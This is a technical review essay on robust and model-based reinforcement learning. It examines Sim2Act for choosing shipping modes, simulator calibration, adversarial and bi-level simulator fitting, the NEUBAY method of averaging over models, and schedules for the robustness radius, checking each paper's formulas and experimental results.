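Sim2Act uses perturbation groups to train a policy that decides how to ship customers' orders. It also gives some prediction errors more weight than others when fitting the simulator. Cao and colleagues report that the policy loses almost no reward under perturbation and that, without perturbation, it earns slightly more than its predecessor. However, they measure rewards with a learned simulator, and the group baseline explains only part of the result.

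### Sim2Dec and the shipping problem

Bai, Wang and colleagues introduced Sim2Act's predecessor, Sim2Dec, in *Supply Chain Optimization via Generative Simulation and Iterative Decision Policies* (2025). For each order, the policy receives details such as the product, quantity, destination and required delivery time, and picks one of four shipping modes. Faster modes usually cost more. The simulator, a recurrent network fitted to past orders, then predicts whether the order is at risk of delay, how many days it will take, and whether it will arrive on time. The reward is the sum of the on-time rate and the profit, each scaled to between 0 and 1.

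Each order involves only one decision, so simulator errors can't compound over a long rollout as they do for a walking robot, but they can still make the wrong mode look best. Sim2Dec trains its policy on the simulator's predictions and each mode's average reward in past records, without any protection against these errors.

### The calibrator

A simulator with a small average error can still rank two actions wrongly, as in the grasping example. Cao and colleagues respond with a *calibrator*, which gives each action a weight that depends on the state:

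b(s, a; w) = exp(⟨s, w_a⟩) / Σᵢ exp(⟨s, w_aᵢ⟩).

Here ⟨s, w_a⟩ is a weighted sum of the state's features, with separate coefficients w_a for each action. In every state, the weights of the K actions add up to 1. The simulator and the calibrator then have opposite goals for the loss

J(w, θ) = Σᵢ E_data[ b(s, aᵢ; w) · ‖y − S(s, a; θ)‖ ],

where S(s, a; θ) is the simulator's prediction and y is the recorded next state and reward. Training alternates between two updates until the error on validation data stops improving:

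1. Hold the simulator fixed and change w to raise J, which should move weight to actions with large errors.
2. Hold w fixed and change θ to lower J, which should reduce those errors.

The formula as printed can't do this. Every term i in the sum uses the same error, the one for the recorded action a, and the weights add up to 1, so J is the ordinary average error and doesn't depend on w. Cao and colleagues probably meant to multiply each error by the weight of the recorded action, b(s, a; w), which would fit their description.

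Even then, the calibrator would favour common actions. Suppose that for one kind of order, planners chose road transport 90 per cent of the time and air freight 10 per cent. The simulator's average error is 0.1 for road and 0.5 for air. The calibrator maximises

0.9 · 0.1 · b(road) + 0.1 · 0.5 · b(air) = 0.09 · b(road) + 0.05 · b(air),

so it moves the weight to road, although the error for air is five times as large. Dividing each error by the frequency of its mode would solve this, at the price of noisier updates from the few air shipments.

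The loss also ignores whether an error changes the ranking. If two modes are truly worth 0.70 and 0.65 and the simulator predicts 0.64 and 0.66, errors of only 0.06 and 0.01 reverse their order. If the true values are 0.90 and 0.10 and the predictions are 0.90 and 0.40, an error of 0.30 leaves the order unchanged. Cao and colleagues want to correct errors of the first kind, but the calibrator responds only to an error's size.

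The measured gains in accuracy are small. The table shows the average accuracy of the three predictions and the accuracy for one frequently used shipping mode before and after calibration.

| Dataset | Orders | Sim2Dec | Sim2Act | One frequent mode, before | One frequent mode, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataCo | 165,445 | 93.51% | 93.52% | 91.50% | 91.55% |
| GlobalStore | 51,290 | 95.85% | 96.50% | 94.47% | 95.31% |
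| OAS | 28,136 | 62.58% | 62.79% | 56.94% | 57.18% |

Sim2Act gives an average accuracy of 96.5 per cent on GlobalStore, but its three separate accuracies average 97.4 per cent, so one of the printed figures is probably wrong. Cao and colleagues highlight the gains on frequent modes, but they calibrated the simulator because simulators tend to be less accurate for rare and risky modes.

### The policy's loss

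Each order gets a perturbation group of M states s̃ᵢ, and the simulator predicts a reward rᵢ for the policy's action aᵢ in each. With r̄ as the mean reward, the group loss is

L_group = −(1/M) · Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄) · log π(aᵢ | s̃ᵢ).

Lowering this loss makes actions with above-average rewards more likely. The full loss adds a second term, the *utility gap*:

L = η · L_group + (r* − r(s, a)).

Here r(s, a) is the predicted reward in the unperturbed state, and r* is a target, such as an expert's reward. If the target is a constant, it doesn't affect the gradient, so closing the gap means maximising r(s, a). The number η sets the weight of the group loss.

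A group baseline leaves the objective an average, apart from a factor of 1 − 1/M. Sim2Act therefore maximises

E[r(s, a)] + η · (1 − 1/M) · E[r(s̃, a)],

a weighted sum of nominal reward and average reward under perturbation. Cao and colleagues also state a limit on how far the reward may drop under perturbation, but the loss contains no term for that drop.

If η is too small, the policy may not be robust at all. Suppose action A always gives a reward of 0.5, while action B gives 1 in the original state and 0 in every perturbed one. The states are so similar that the policy takes the same action in all of them. With M = 8 and η = 1, A scores 0.5 + 0.875 · 0.5 = 0.94 and B scores 1, so the policy chooses B. It chooses A only when η exceeds about 1.14.

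The printed loss uses all M actions, but the paper's text also describes a different update, in which the policy learns only from the action with the highest reward in the group. That update would favour risky actions. Suppose B instead earns 1 in a random 20 per cent of perturbed states and 0 in the rest, and the policy picks A and B equally often. Each of the eight samples then has a 10 per cent chance of being a successful B. The best sample is a B 57 per cent of the time, so training would make B more likely even though its average reward is 0.2, compared with 0.5 for A.

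### Which part could reduce variance or prevent collapse

Cao and colleagues claim that group-relative learning reduces variance by acting as a control variate, and that it prevents over-conservative collapse. The main text states this in one sentence and leaves the formal statements and proofs to an appendix. Readers can work out from the loss alone which parts of the method could have these effects.

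The group mean can reduce variance by removing differences in reward between orders, but it doesn't remove differences between the perturbed states of one order, because Sim2Act tries only one action in each state.

With four shipping modes, it is simpler to have the simulator predict the reward of every mode in every perturbed state, which takes 32 predictions for a group of eight states. The policy's expected reward in each state is then an exact sum over the four modes, and its gradient has no noise from sampling actions. A group baseline is more useful when there are too many actions to evaluate them all.

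The baseline doesn't change which policy is best, so it can't prevent collapse. Two other features of Sim2Act can help prevent it. Sim2Act averages over perturbations instead of training against the worst one, and its utility gap keeps rewarding good performance in the original state. In the earlier 100-step task, starting was worth 2.4 in the nominal model and −1.2 against an adversary with a separate budget at each step. With these values and M = 8, Sim2Act's objective favors starting over doing nothing as long as η is below about 2.3, but a larger η would bring the collapse back.

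The policy also has little opportunity to collapse in the shipping task, because it can't refuse an order. The closest equivalent would be to send every order by the safest mode, at the expense of profit.

### Results with and without perturbation

Cao and colleagues randomly split each dataset into 80 per cent for training, 10 for validation and 10 for testing, as Bai and colleagues did. The next table gives scores without perturbation, and its last three columns give the sum of on-time rate and profit. DQN, like PPO, is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

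| Method | DataCo, on time | DataCo, profit | DataCo, total | GlobalStore, total | OAS, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded decisions | 0.524 | 0.036 | 0.561 | 0.417 | 0.480 |
| Linear programming | 0.516 | 0.543 | 1.060 | 0.955 | 0.608 |
| DQN | 0.528 | 0.207 | 0.735 | 1.215 | 0.482 |
| PPO | 0.534 | 0.000 | 0.534 | 0.348 | 0.487 |
| Sim2Dec | 0.540 | 0.564 | 1.103 | 1.272 | 0.649 |
| Sim2Act | 0.545 | 0.579 | 1.123 | 1.291 | 0.672 |

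Sim2Act beats Sim2Dec by between 1.4 and 3.4 per cent, mostly through higher profit. On OAS, its on-time rate is slightly lower.

Bai and colleagues say that linear programming enumerates all possible strategies and their rewards on the test set. If it did so with the same reward as the other methods, none of them could beat it, but at least one does. It must have searched a narrower set of strategies or used a different objective, so its score isn't an upper limit and doesn't show how much room for improvement remains.

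Cao and colleagues test robustness by adding either Gaussian noise in the latent space, shaped by the simulator's covariance, or unstructured noise on the inputs. On DataCo, Sim2Act's total falls by 0.1 per cent as the noise increases, from 1.1232 to 1.1222, while Sim2Dec's falls by 6.3 per cent, from 1.1034 to 1.0342. Sim2Act's total falls from 0.6717 to 0.6705 on OAS and stays at about 1.29 on GlobalStore.

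Sim2Act also improves on Sim2Dec in the worst outcomes. Under latent noise on DataCo, the average over the worst 5 per cent of outcomes (CVaR) is 0.61 for Sim2Act and 0.53 for Sim2Dec. Sim2Dec scores 0.67 without noise. Neither part of Sim2Act's loss gives extra weight to bad outcomes, so this gain is a by-product of training on perturbed states with a recalibrated simulator.

An ablation tests calibration and perturbation training separately. On DataCo, calibration alone reduces the profit loss under perturbation from 6.9 to 4.8 per cent. That removes less than a third of the loss, and perturbation training presumably accounts for most of the rest. On OAS, perturbation training alone reduces the loss in on-time deliveries from 0.37 to 0.22 per cent. Combining the two gives the most consistent results across the datasets.

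None of these comparisons isolates the effect of using the group mean as the baseline, which would require training a second policy on the same perturbed states with a different baseline or none. The experimental setup also lists two robust methods, RARL and EPOpt, for comparison, but the main table of scores omits them.

### Rewards from a learned simulator

The records contain outcomes only for the modes that planners chose. If a policy picks another mode, its real outcome is unknown, so Bai and colleagues compute profit and on-time rates from the simulator's predictions. Sim2Act follows the same protocol. Its scores therefore appear to measure success in a learned simulator, where a policy that exploits the simulator's errors would also do well.

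The differences between methods are small compared with the simulator's errors. On DataCo, Sim2Act's on-time rate is half a percentage point above Sim2Dec's, while its simulator wrongly predicts whether an order arrives on time in 3.8 per cent of test cases. That error rate applies to the modes planners chose and may be higher for other modes. On OAS, the simulator predicts the right number of delivery days for only 39 per cent of orders.

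Part of Sim2Act's advantage could also come from a change of simulator. The scores for Sim2Dec, linear programming and DQN match those in Bai and colleagues' paper to four decimal places, so they probably come from the older simulator, but Cao and colleagues may have scored Sim2Act in the recalibrated one.

Analysts can use recorded outcomes to check some of a policy's choices. If the policy chooses air freight for an order that went by air, the true result is known. A policy that agreed with the planners on a quarter of DataCo's test orders could be checked against about 4,100 real outcomes, enough to estimate an on-time rate to within about 1.5 percentage points. Analysts would have to correct the estimate because planners chose different modes for different kinds of orders.

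The test perturbations are also similar to the training ones. The latent noise comes from the same kind of distribution in both cases, and its covariance doesn't reliably measure the simulator's epistemic uncertainty. The unstructured noise is a more independent test, but it also only perturbs the details of individual orders. Neither kind of noise represents a change in how outcomes depend on the shipping mode, such as when a port strike delays all sea freight.

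Bai and colleagues ran a test closer to this on the simulator alone. They split DataCo by delivery time so that the training and test orders had different distributions, and found that it still roughly reproduced the test distribution. Scoring policies on such a split would be a harder test than adding noise.

A drop of 0.1 per cent could also occur because the policy sends nearly every order by the same mode, however noisy the order details are. To rule this out, we would need to know how often the policy picks each mode and how well the best single mode would do.

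The same figures would help assess the paper's other aim, keeping actions that are risky but rewarding. None of the main measures counts such actions. Sim2Act's high profit suggests that it hasn't become too cautious, but Sim2Dec's profit is nearly as high, so the experiments don't show that Sim2Act kept the policy from becoming too cautious.

### Fitting the simulator against an adversarial policy

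Other researchers use a policy to determine which simulator errors matter. *Adversarial Counterfactual Environment Model Learning* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2022) presents an early example, GALILEO. An adversarial policy produces a distribution of states and actions on which the simulator predicts badly, and the simulator then trains on that distribution. This addresses the problem with air freight, because the weight of an error no longer depends only on how often planners chose the action.

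Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, state the goal as a minimax problem:

min_M̂ max_π |J(π, M) − J(π, M̂)|.

The simulator M̂ should predict the real return of every policy well, including the policy whose return it predicts worst. Distributionally robust optimisation instead solves for a policy, against an adversary that picks the simulator.

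Searching for the worst policy directly is difficult, so they use a bound. Let W(s, a) be the Wasserstein distance between the real and predicted distributions of the next state, and let L limit how much the value can change per unit of distance between states. Then

|J(π, M) − J(π, M̂)| ≤ γL · E[ Σₜ γᵗ W(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where the policy runs in the real world. The sum on the right has the form of a return, with the simulator's error as the reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning can therefore find a policy that collects as much error as possible.

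Suppose the error is 1 on a single transition and 0 everywhere else. With γ = 0.99, a policy that avoids the transition accumulates no error, while one that repeats it at every step accumulates a discounted total of 100. An average over recorded data would not show this difference if the transition is rare there.

The theorem gives only an upper bound, although Dann and colleagues call the result a duality. A policy can collect large errors that have no effect on its return. Their example is a television showing static in the background, which a simulator for control does not need to reproduce. The Wasserstein error still includes the static, so the policy may collect useless data about it.

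The algorithm repeatedly trains a critic network to estimate the simulator's error by distinguishing real from simulated next states, trains a policy to seek out that error in the real environment, and refits the simulator to the new data. The next table compares the resulting errors with those of a simulator fitted in the standard way. "Sensitive" refers to regions with sudden changes, such as when a foot hits the ground. The initial data covered these regions poorly.

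| Task | Average, standard | Average, adversarial | Sensitive, standard | Sensitive, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.055 | 0.076 | 0.178 | 0.081 |
| Reacher | 0.108 | 0.080 | 0.154 | 0.100 |
| Hopper | 0.100 | 0.068 | 0.140 | 0.075 |
| Swimmer | 0.282 | 0.184 | 0.383 | 0.205 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.232 | 0.134 | 0.235 | 0.135 |

The error in sensitive regions fell by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2, though the average error rose on the pendulum task. But the standard simulator was trained on only the initial data, while the adversarial method could sample new transitions, so the table doesn't separate the benefit of the objective from that of better data.

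A second experiment gave both methods a million steps in the real environment, a physics program. The baseline collected its data with a policy that maximised the task reward. Dann and colleagues then trained new policies entirely inside each learned simulator and tested them in the real environment. Policies from the adversarially fitted simulator came close to the best possible return on all four tasks, while those from the baseline failed on three. A likely reason is that a policy pursuing reward soon stops visiting bad states, so the simulator never learns what happens there. These results are stronger evidence than Sim2Act's scores, because the final test didn't use the learned simulator.

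Putting too much weight on difficult samples made the results less reliable. On Hopper, limiting each sample's weight to 3 gave an error of 0.077 in sensitive regions, with a standard deviation of 0.006 across five training runs. With a limit of 10, the error was 0.119 and the standard deviation was 0.016. Sim2Act's weights can't exceed 1, but they can fall close to 0, which would leave the simulator with almost no training signal for some actions.

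### Tuning the simulator for real performance

A simulator can also be useful without being accurate, provided that it produces a good policy. Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality*, make this the objective:

max_θ J(π_θ, M),

where π_θ is the policy that results from training in a simulator with parameters θ. The inner level trains the policy in the simulator. The outer level runs it in the real world and changes θ to raise the real return.

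The outer level requires calculating how a change in the simulator alters the trained policy. Anand and colleagues do this by differentiating the condition that the policy's gradient is zero at the end of training. ROMBRL uses the same technique, but with the policy as the leader and the simulator responding by lowering the policy's return. Here the simulator is the leader and the policy adapts to it.

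A wrong parameter can compensate for another error. Suppose a drone's real motors produce 10 per cent less thrust than the simulated ones. A policy trained with the correct mass will use too little power and sink. Making the simulated drone 11 per cent too heavy corrects this, because the policy learns to use more power. The adjusted simulator works for hovering but may be wrong for other manoeuvres.

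Anand and colleagues tested the method on a simulated quadcopter that had to hold its position. The simulator started with half the true mass, and the policy trained in it made the quadcopter settle in the wrong place. After they tuned the simulator, the policy was close to optimal, although the simulated mass still differed from the true one. The "real world" was a second copy of the same simulator, and fine-tuning the policy directly in that copy also improved its performance. The experiment shows that the gradient works, but not that tuning a simulator is better than tuning the policy.

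The method finds only a local optimum and doesn't account for epistemic uncertainty. Like the algorithm of Dann and colleagues, it also needs new real outcomes, which a fixed set of shipping records can't provide. A company could obtain some by sending a small share of its orders by a randomly chosen shipping mode. These orders would add data on rarely used modes, and the company could set some of them aside to test the policy without relying on the simulator.

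## Keeping average performance: averaging over models, adapting after deployment and setting the radius

After deployment, a policy with memory can try an action that the data don't cover, observe the result and adjust. It accepts a small loss in exchange for information, as a company does when it sends a few orders by a rarely used shipping mode. A policy trained against the worst case rarely does this, because the worst case for an unknown action is usually bad. Ni and colleagues use this argument against built-in pessimism, and their algorithm, NEUBAY, has neither an uncertainty penalty nor an adversary.

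### Averaging over models with memory

NEUBAY's objective is

max_π E_{M∼posterior}[ J(π, M) ],

where the policy π chooses each action from the whole history of states, actions and rewards. This is the average-case objective, with the posterior over models as the distribution. For any policy, this average is at least as high as the worst result over the same models.

Domain randomisation also averages over models, but it often trains a policy whose only input is the current state. Such a policy has to pick the action that does best on average across all the models. NEUBAY's policy can use its memory to infer which model it is acting in.

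Ni and colleagues illustrate the difference with two slot-machine arms. The data contain 1,000 pulls of the first arm, which has a 50% chance of paying 1, and none of the second. The policy gets 100 pulls after deployment.

Suppose an agent trains with an uncertainty penalty of weight λ. The ensemble predicts a reward of 0.5 for the familiar arm, with a disagreement of 0.03, and 0.6 for the untested arm, with a disagreement of 0.3. For any λ above 0.37, the agent always pulls the familiar arm, so it never gets the data that could correct its estimate for the untested arm.

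The next table compares this agent with a simple rule that uses memory: pull the untested arm 10 times, and keep pulling it only if it paid at least six times. The entries are average total payoffs, calculated for the five payoff probabilities that Ni and colleagues used in their test.

| True payoff probability of the untested arm | Always the familiar arm | Test 10 times, then choose |
|---|---|---|
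| 0.01 | 50 | 45.1 |
| 0.30 | 50 | 47.1 |
| 0.55 | 50 | 52.8 |
| 0.70 | 50 | 67.3 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 99.0 |

The rule loses at most about 5 points and can gain 49. Ni and colleagues' trained agent shows the same pattern. It earns slightly lower returns than the penalised agent when the untested arm is worse and clearly higher returns when that arm is better.

If the untested arm's payoff probability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the rule earns 60.2 on average over 100 pulls. A memoryless policy earns 50 on average whichever arm it picks, because the untested arm's expected payoff is also 0.5. With only 20 pulls, there is less time to use the test results, so the rule's advantage is smaller: it earns 11.1 on average, compared with 10 for a memoryless policy.

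### When the average needs less data than the worst case

Ni and colleagues formalise the gap with a *coverage ratio*. For a policy π and a candidate model M, it is

C(π, M) = (mean squared error of M where π goes) / (mean squared error of M on the data),

with the error measured in total variation from the true model. The ratio is large if M is accurate on the data but wrong where the policy goes.

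The *robust coverage ratio* is the largest ratio over all the models in the uncertainty set. The *Bayesian coverage ratio* averages the numerator and the denominator separately over the posterior, then divides. Suppose one model has an error of 0.02 where the policy goes and 0.01 on the data, while another has errors of 0.5 and 0. The second model's ratio is infinite, so the robust ratio is too. If the second model has posterior probability 0.1, the Bayesian ratio is (0.9 · 0.02 + 0.1 · 0.5) / (0.9 · 0.01), or about 7.6. The Bayesian ratio is never higher than the largest ratio among the models in the posterior.

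For γ above ½, their theorem constructs a bandit in which, with positive probability, the Bayesian policy's return exceeds the robust policy's by more than

K · (√C_robust − √C_Bayes).

K shrinks with the square root of the number of records. C_Bayes is the larger of two Bayesian ratios, one for the truly best policy and one for the Bayesian policy. The theorem shows only that such a case exists, not that averaging is usually better.

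The proof also has a gap because it uses only the rewards to calculate how well the data distinguish two candidate bandits, although the data also show which arm produced each reward. Including that information shrinks the first term by a factor of about 5.7, so the argument works only if the robust ratio is more than 32 times the Bayesian one.

### Why NEUBAY uses long imagined rollouts

Without a penalty, overestimated values become the main danger. After an imagined rollout of H steps, the training target for the first action's value is

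r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_{H−1} + γᴴ · Q,

where Q is the critic's estimate of all the rewards after the rollout ends. If rollouts are short, many of them end in states from which no rollout ever starts. Training then uses the critic's values for those states but never corrects them, and the policy favours actions that lead to the overestimated ones.

A longer rollout gives the critic's estimate less weight in the target. With γ = 0.99, if the critic overestimates by 100, the target rises by 95 for a 5-step rollout, 53 for 64 steps and 0.6 for 512 steps. The target then depends more on the imagined rewards, which become less reliable as the simulator's errors compound.

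NEUBAY limits those errors in two ways. The first is *layer normalisation*, which rescales the features inside each network to a fixed size. This caps how far the predicted state can move in one step, so total movement grows at most linearly with the number of steps. On one HalfCheetah dataset, predictions without layer normalisation diverged within about 10 steps.

The second is a cut-off that ends a rollout when NEUBAY's 100 networks disagree by more than a threshold, which is their largest disagreement on any recorded state and action. The critic then estimates the remaining return. In 21 of the 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps.

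Lowering the threshold reduced the average score on the 12 walking datasets in D4RL from 80.1 with the largest disagreement as the threshold to 69.6 with the 99.9th percentile, 45.1 with the 99th and 22.5 with the 90th. The lowest threshold limits rollouts to roughly 1 to 10 steps, a common length in earlier methods. When training failed, the critic's values were far above the policy's actual returns.

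The cut-off works only if disagreement rises with error. On the HalfCheetah dataset, the rank correlation between the two was 0.80. In the image-based simulators that Berger and colleagues tested, disagreement could fall while the error grew. NEUBAY would then keep training on inaccurate rollouts, with no penalty to limit their effect.

### Results on 33 datasets

Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on walking robots from two benchmarks, D4RL and NeoRL, on a robot arm that handles a pen, a door and a hammer (Adroit), and on a four-legged robot that navigates a maze (AntMaze). They count a method as among the best on a dataset if its average isn't significantly below the highest.

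| Data | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

NEUBAY set new records on seven datasets, three of them by a statistically significant margin. But its average score was lower than the best conservative method's on every benchmark: 80.1 against 83.6 on D4RL walking, 64.7 against 73.3 on NeoRL, 21.1 against 28.1 on Adroit (compared only with methods that use a simulator) and about 29 against 65 on AntMaze. Conservative methods have the clearest advantage when the data cover only a narrow range of behaviour. For example, on Hopper with medium data, NEUBAY scored 54.2 and the best conservative method scored 110.8.

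Averaging over models had mixed results on two datasets of random actions. On Walker2d, ROMBRL matched the score for standing still (21.7), while NEUBAY scored 34.1, so its robot must have moved. On Hopper, NEUBAY's mean score was 24.5, with a standard deviation of 28.5 across runs. Standing still scores 31.3 there, so the robot probably fell in some runs.

Comparisons between separately developed methods also reflect many other design differences. The next table compares versions of NEUBAY that differ only in the penalty or the memory. The Adroit and AntMaze rows leave out datasets on which NEUBAY scored about zero.

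| Benchmark | No penalty | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 | No penalty, no memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 | 75.8 |
| NeoRL walking (9) | 64.7 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 | 66.8 |
| Adroit (3) | 42.2 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 | 36.4 |
| AntMaze (4) | 43.2 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 | 1.3 |

Strong penalties lowered every average, but the right penalty raised the score on Hopper with medium data from 54.2 to 105.8. The comparison is biased towards training without a penalty, because the penalised runs reused settings that Ni and colleagues had chosen for the unpenalised version. Memory was essential in the maze, helped somewhat on two benchmarks and slightly lowered the average on NeoRL. So most of NEUBAY's performance on walking tasks doesn't come from adapting after deployment.

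Ni and colleagues chose two settings for each dataset by testing policies in the true environment, as many earlier papers did. On the D4RL walking tasks, they tried up to 15 combinations per dataset. Engineers with only recorded data couldn't choose settings this way. The tests used the same physics that had produced the data, so they measure NEUBAY's nominal performance and not its performance under changed dynamics.

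### When trying an unknown action could do permanent harm

In the bandit, a bad pull loses at most one point. Suppose instead that a robot has 100 objects to pick up and its familiar grasp works half the time. A new grasp either works every time or breaks the gripper on the first attempt, which ends the job. If the posterior gives the new grasp a 60 per cent chance of working, trying it picks up 60 objects on average, compared with 50 for the familiar grasp. A policy that maximises the average will therefore try the new grasp, with a 40 per cent chance of breaking the gripper.

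Including the damage in the reward can keep the policy from trying the new grasp, but only if the posterior includes the possibility of damage. If a broken gripper subtracts 100 points, trying the new grasp is worth 60 − 40 = 20, and the policy stays with the familiar one. But an ensemble fitted to data without any broken grippers is unlikely to predict one. An uncertainty penalty discourages the new grasp because it is unfamiliar, so it can prevent harm that the simulator can't predict.

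Ni and colleagues recommend NEUBAY for settings that permit adaptation after deployment, and suggest bringing back uncertainty penalties where safety is critical. They therefore accept the objection for irreversible failures, but the case for averaging still holds where a failed attempt does little harm and the policy can use what it learns many times.

### Being cautious about the belief

A policy can also adapt and still allow for error in what it has inferred. In *Group Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Latent Variables*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2022) sort possible environments into groups and assign each group a probability. These probabilities form a belief, which is updated by Bayes' rule during an episode. The policy then maximises its return under the worst belief within a distance ξ of the current one.

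Suppose a policy earns 10 in the first group and 2 in the second, and ξ = 0.2 lets each probability move by up to 0.2. The belief starts at 50:50, so the worst allowed belief is 30:70 and the guaranteed value is 4.4. After evidence for the first group moves the belief to 95:5, the worst allowed belief is 75:25 and the guaranteed value is 8. The plain average rises from 6 to 9.6, while the worst case over groups stays at 2 however much evidence arrives.

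Grouping also limits the pessimism, because the adversary can shift probability between groups but can't single out the worst environment within a group. Xu and colleagues prove that, for the same ξ, a policy's guaranteed value is at least as high with a belief over groups as with a belief over individual environments.

They tested this on a HalfCheetah with one of six joints disabled and one of three torso masses, giving 18 environments in six groups. Raising ξ to 0.2 made the policy more robust to wrong beliefs, but training often became unstable at 0.25 or above. Without the groups, training was unstable even at 0.05.

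### A radius from the data or from the expected disturbance

Iyengar's formula for the KL radius needs many records of each state and action, which continuous data don't provide. Ni and colleagues cite a bound that uses the total number of records, n. If one of N candidate models is exactly right, then with probability 1 − δ the best-fitting one has a mean squared error on the data, in total variation, of at most

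2 · log(N/δ) / n.

With N = 100 and δ = 0.05, the typical error is at most 0.039 for 10,000 records and 0.0039 for a million. A hundred times as much data therefore justifies a radius a tenth as large. But the bound assumes that the true model is among the candidates, and it doesn't cover states outside the data.

Conformal calibration, which LUCID uses, instead sets the radius from prediction errors on held-out recordings. With both approaches, the radius reflects the conditions during data collection. If the floor will be more slippery after deployment, engineers have to base the radius on the change they expect.

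For a Gaussian prediction with standard deviation σ, shifting the mean by d gives a KL divergence of d²/(2σ²). Suppose a simulator predicts that a block will slide 10 cm, with a standard deviation of 1 cm. A radius of 0.125 nats covers a shift of 0.5 cm, but a shift four times as large, 2 cm, needs a radius 16 times as large, 2 nats. This roughly fits Chen and colleagues' tests on Hopper, where four times as much noise required a radius of 20 or more instead of 1, although they used random noise rather than a constant shift.

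### Raising the radius during training

A radius that suits a fully trained policy may be too large early in training. *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal, 2025) therefore starts with a small radius and adjusts it during training using β, the rate at which the worst-case value at one step falls as the radius grows. For a KL ball, β equals 1/η in the dual formula. For action B, which gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, β is about 2.4 per nat at a radius of 0.01 and 0.46 at a radius of 0.51.

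After each round of training, the radius changes from ε to

ε − κ · [ γ/(1 − γ) · β̄ + 2α(ε − ε_target) ],

where β̄ is the average of β over recent data, κ is a step size and α sets how strongly the radius moves towards its target. The first term in the brackets lowers the radius when robustness is expensive, and the second raises it while it is below the target. The two balance at

ε = ε_target − γ/(1 − γ) · β̄/(2α).

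With γ = 0.99, β̄ = 0.01, α = 1 and a target of 1, the radius settles at about 0.5, so the policy may never train at the target radius. The result also depends on the units of the reward, because doubling all rewards doubles β.

Satheesh and colleagues treat a low β as a sign that the policy copes well with its current radius, but β can also be low because the policy has collapsed. If a robot never starts its task and so earns the same return whatever happens, β is zero and the radius increases at its maximum rate.

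Policies for four simulated robots were trained with three learning algorithms and a target radius of 1. The tests replaced some actions with random ones, added noise to the observations or changed the physics for a whole episode. The self-paced method came first or second in 154 of 180 comparisons, and its returns were on average 24.1 per cent above those of the second-best method.

It is hard to tell how much of this gain comes from robustness to the worst case. The training environment was MuJoCo, a conventional physics program that computes a single next state for each state and action. A KL ball around its prediction contains only that prediction, so the differences between the methods must come from how their networks approximate the formula. A learned simulator that predicts a spread of outcomes would be a better test.

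### Plotting nominal against perturbed reward

Engineers can compare settings by plotting each one with nominal reward on the horizontal axis and perturbed reward on the vertical axis. One setting *dominates* another if it is at least as good on both axes and better on one. The settings that no other setting dominates form the *frontier*. Engineers have to trade nominal performance for robustness only when choosing among these settings.

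Chen and colleagues compared five methods on nine D4RL datasets, with and without noise. MOBILE beat three of the others in both conditions, so the trade-off is between MOBILE and ROMBRL. ROMBRL scored 3.1 points lower than MOBILE without noise and 8.1 points higher with it. If noise occurs in a fraction w of episodes, ROMBRL has the higher average when 8.1w > 3.1(1 − w), or w > 28 per cent.

The next table gives some of Satheesh and colleagues' results. They report no unperturbed scores, so I use scores under the mildest perturbation as a proxy for nominal performance. The Hopper policies were trained with PPO and evaluated under random changes of up to 10 or 50 per cent in the physics. The Walker2d policies were trained with SAC, another standard algorithm, and evaluated under sensor noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.5.

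| Radius during training | Hopper, 10% | Hopper, 50% | Walker2d, 0.1 | Walker2d, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,083 | 416 | 2,600 | 151 |
| Fixed at 1 | 529 | 267 | 1,983 | 172 |
| Rises steadily to 1 | 894 | 413 | 1,925 | 97 |
| Rises when progress stalls (SPACE) | 1,012 | 447 | 2,758 | 152 |
| Repeats radii with high β (ACCEL) | 484 | 319 | 2,084 | 153 |
| Random between 0 and 1 | 540 | 313 | 3,007 | 117 |
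| Self-paced | 1,280 | 474 | 4,188 | 108 |

On Hopper, the self-paced method dominates all the others, so these results show no trade-off. Raising the radius steadily worked much better than keeping it fixed, although both methods ended at a radius of 1, which suggests that a gradual start helps. The self-paced method's further gain could come from its timing or from a smaller final radius. The table includes no fixed radius below 1, so we can't tell from it whether a well-chosen constant radius would do as well.

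On Walker2d, the self-paced method and the fixed radius trade off performance under mild and strong noise. Switching from the self-paced method to the fixed radius loses 2,205 points under mild noise and gains 64 under strong noise, so it raises average performance only if strong noise occurs in more than 97 per cent of episodes. Even that gain is uncertain, because the confidence intervals under strong noise extend at least 36 points either way for both methods. With Hopper and a third algorithm, DDPG, the random radius dominated every other method, including the self-paced one, when the physics changed. The best schedule therefore depends on the task and the algorithm.

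The plot should also include a point for doing nothing, which earns about 1,000 on Hopper if the robot stays upright for a whole episode. The policy with a fixed radius of 1 earned only 529 under mild changes, so its robot almost certainly fell over, although Satheesh and colleagues describe policies trained with a large radius as overly conservative.
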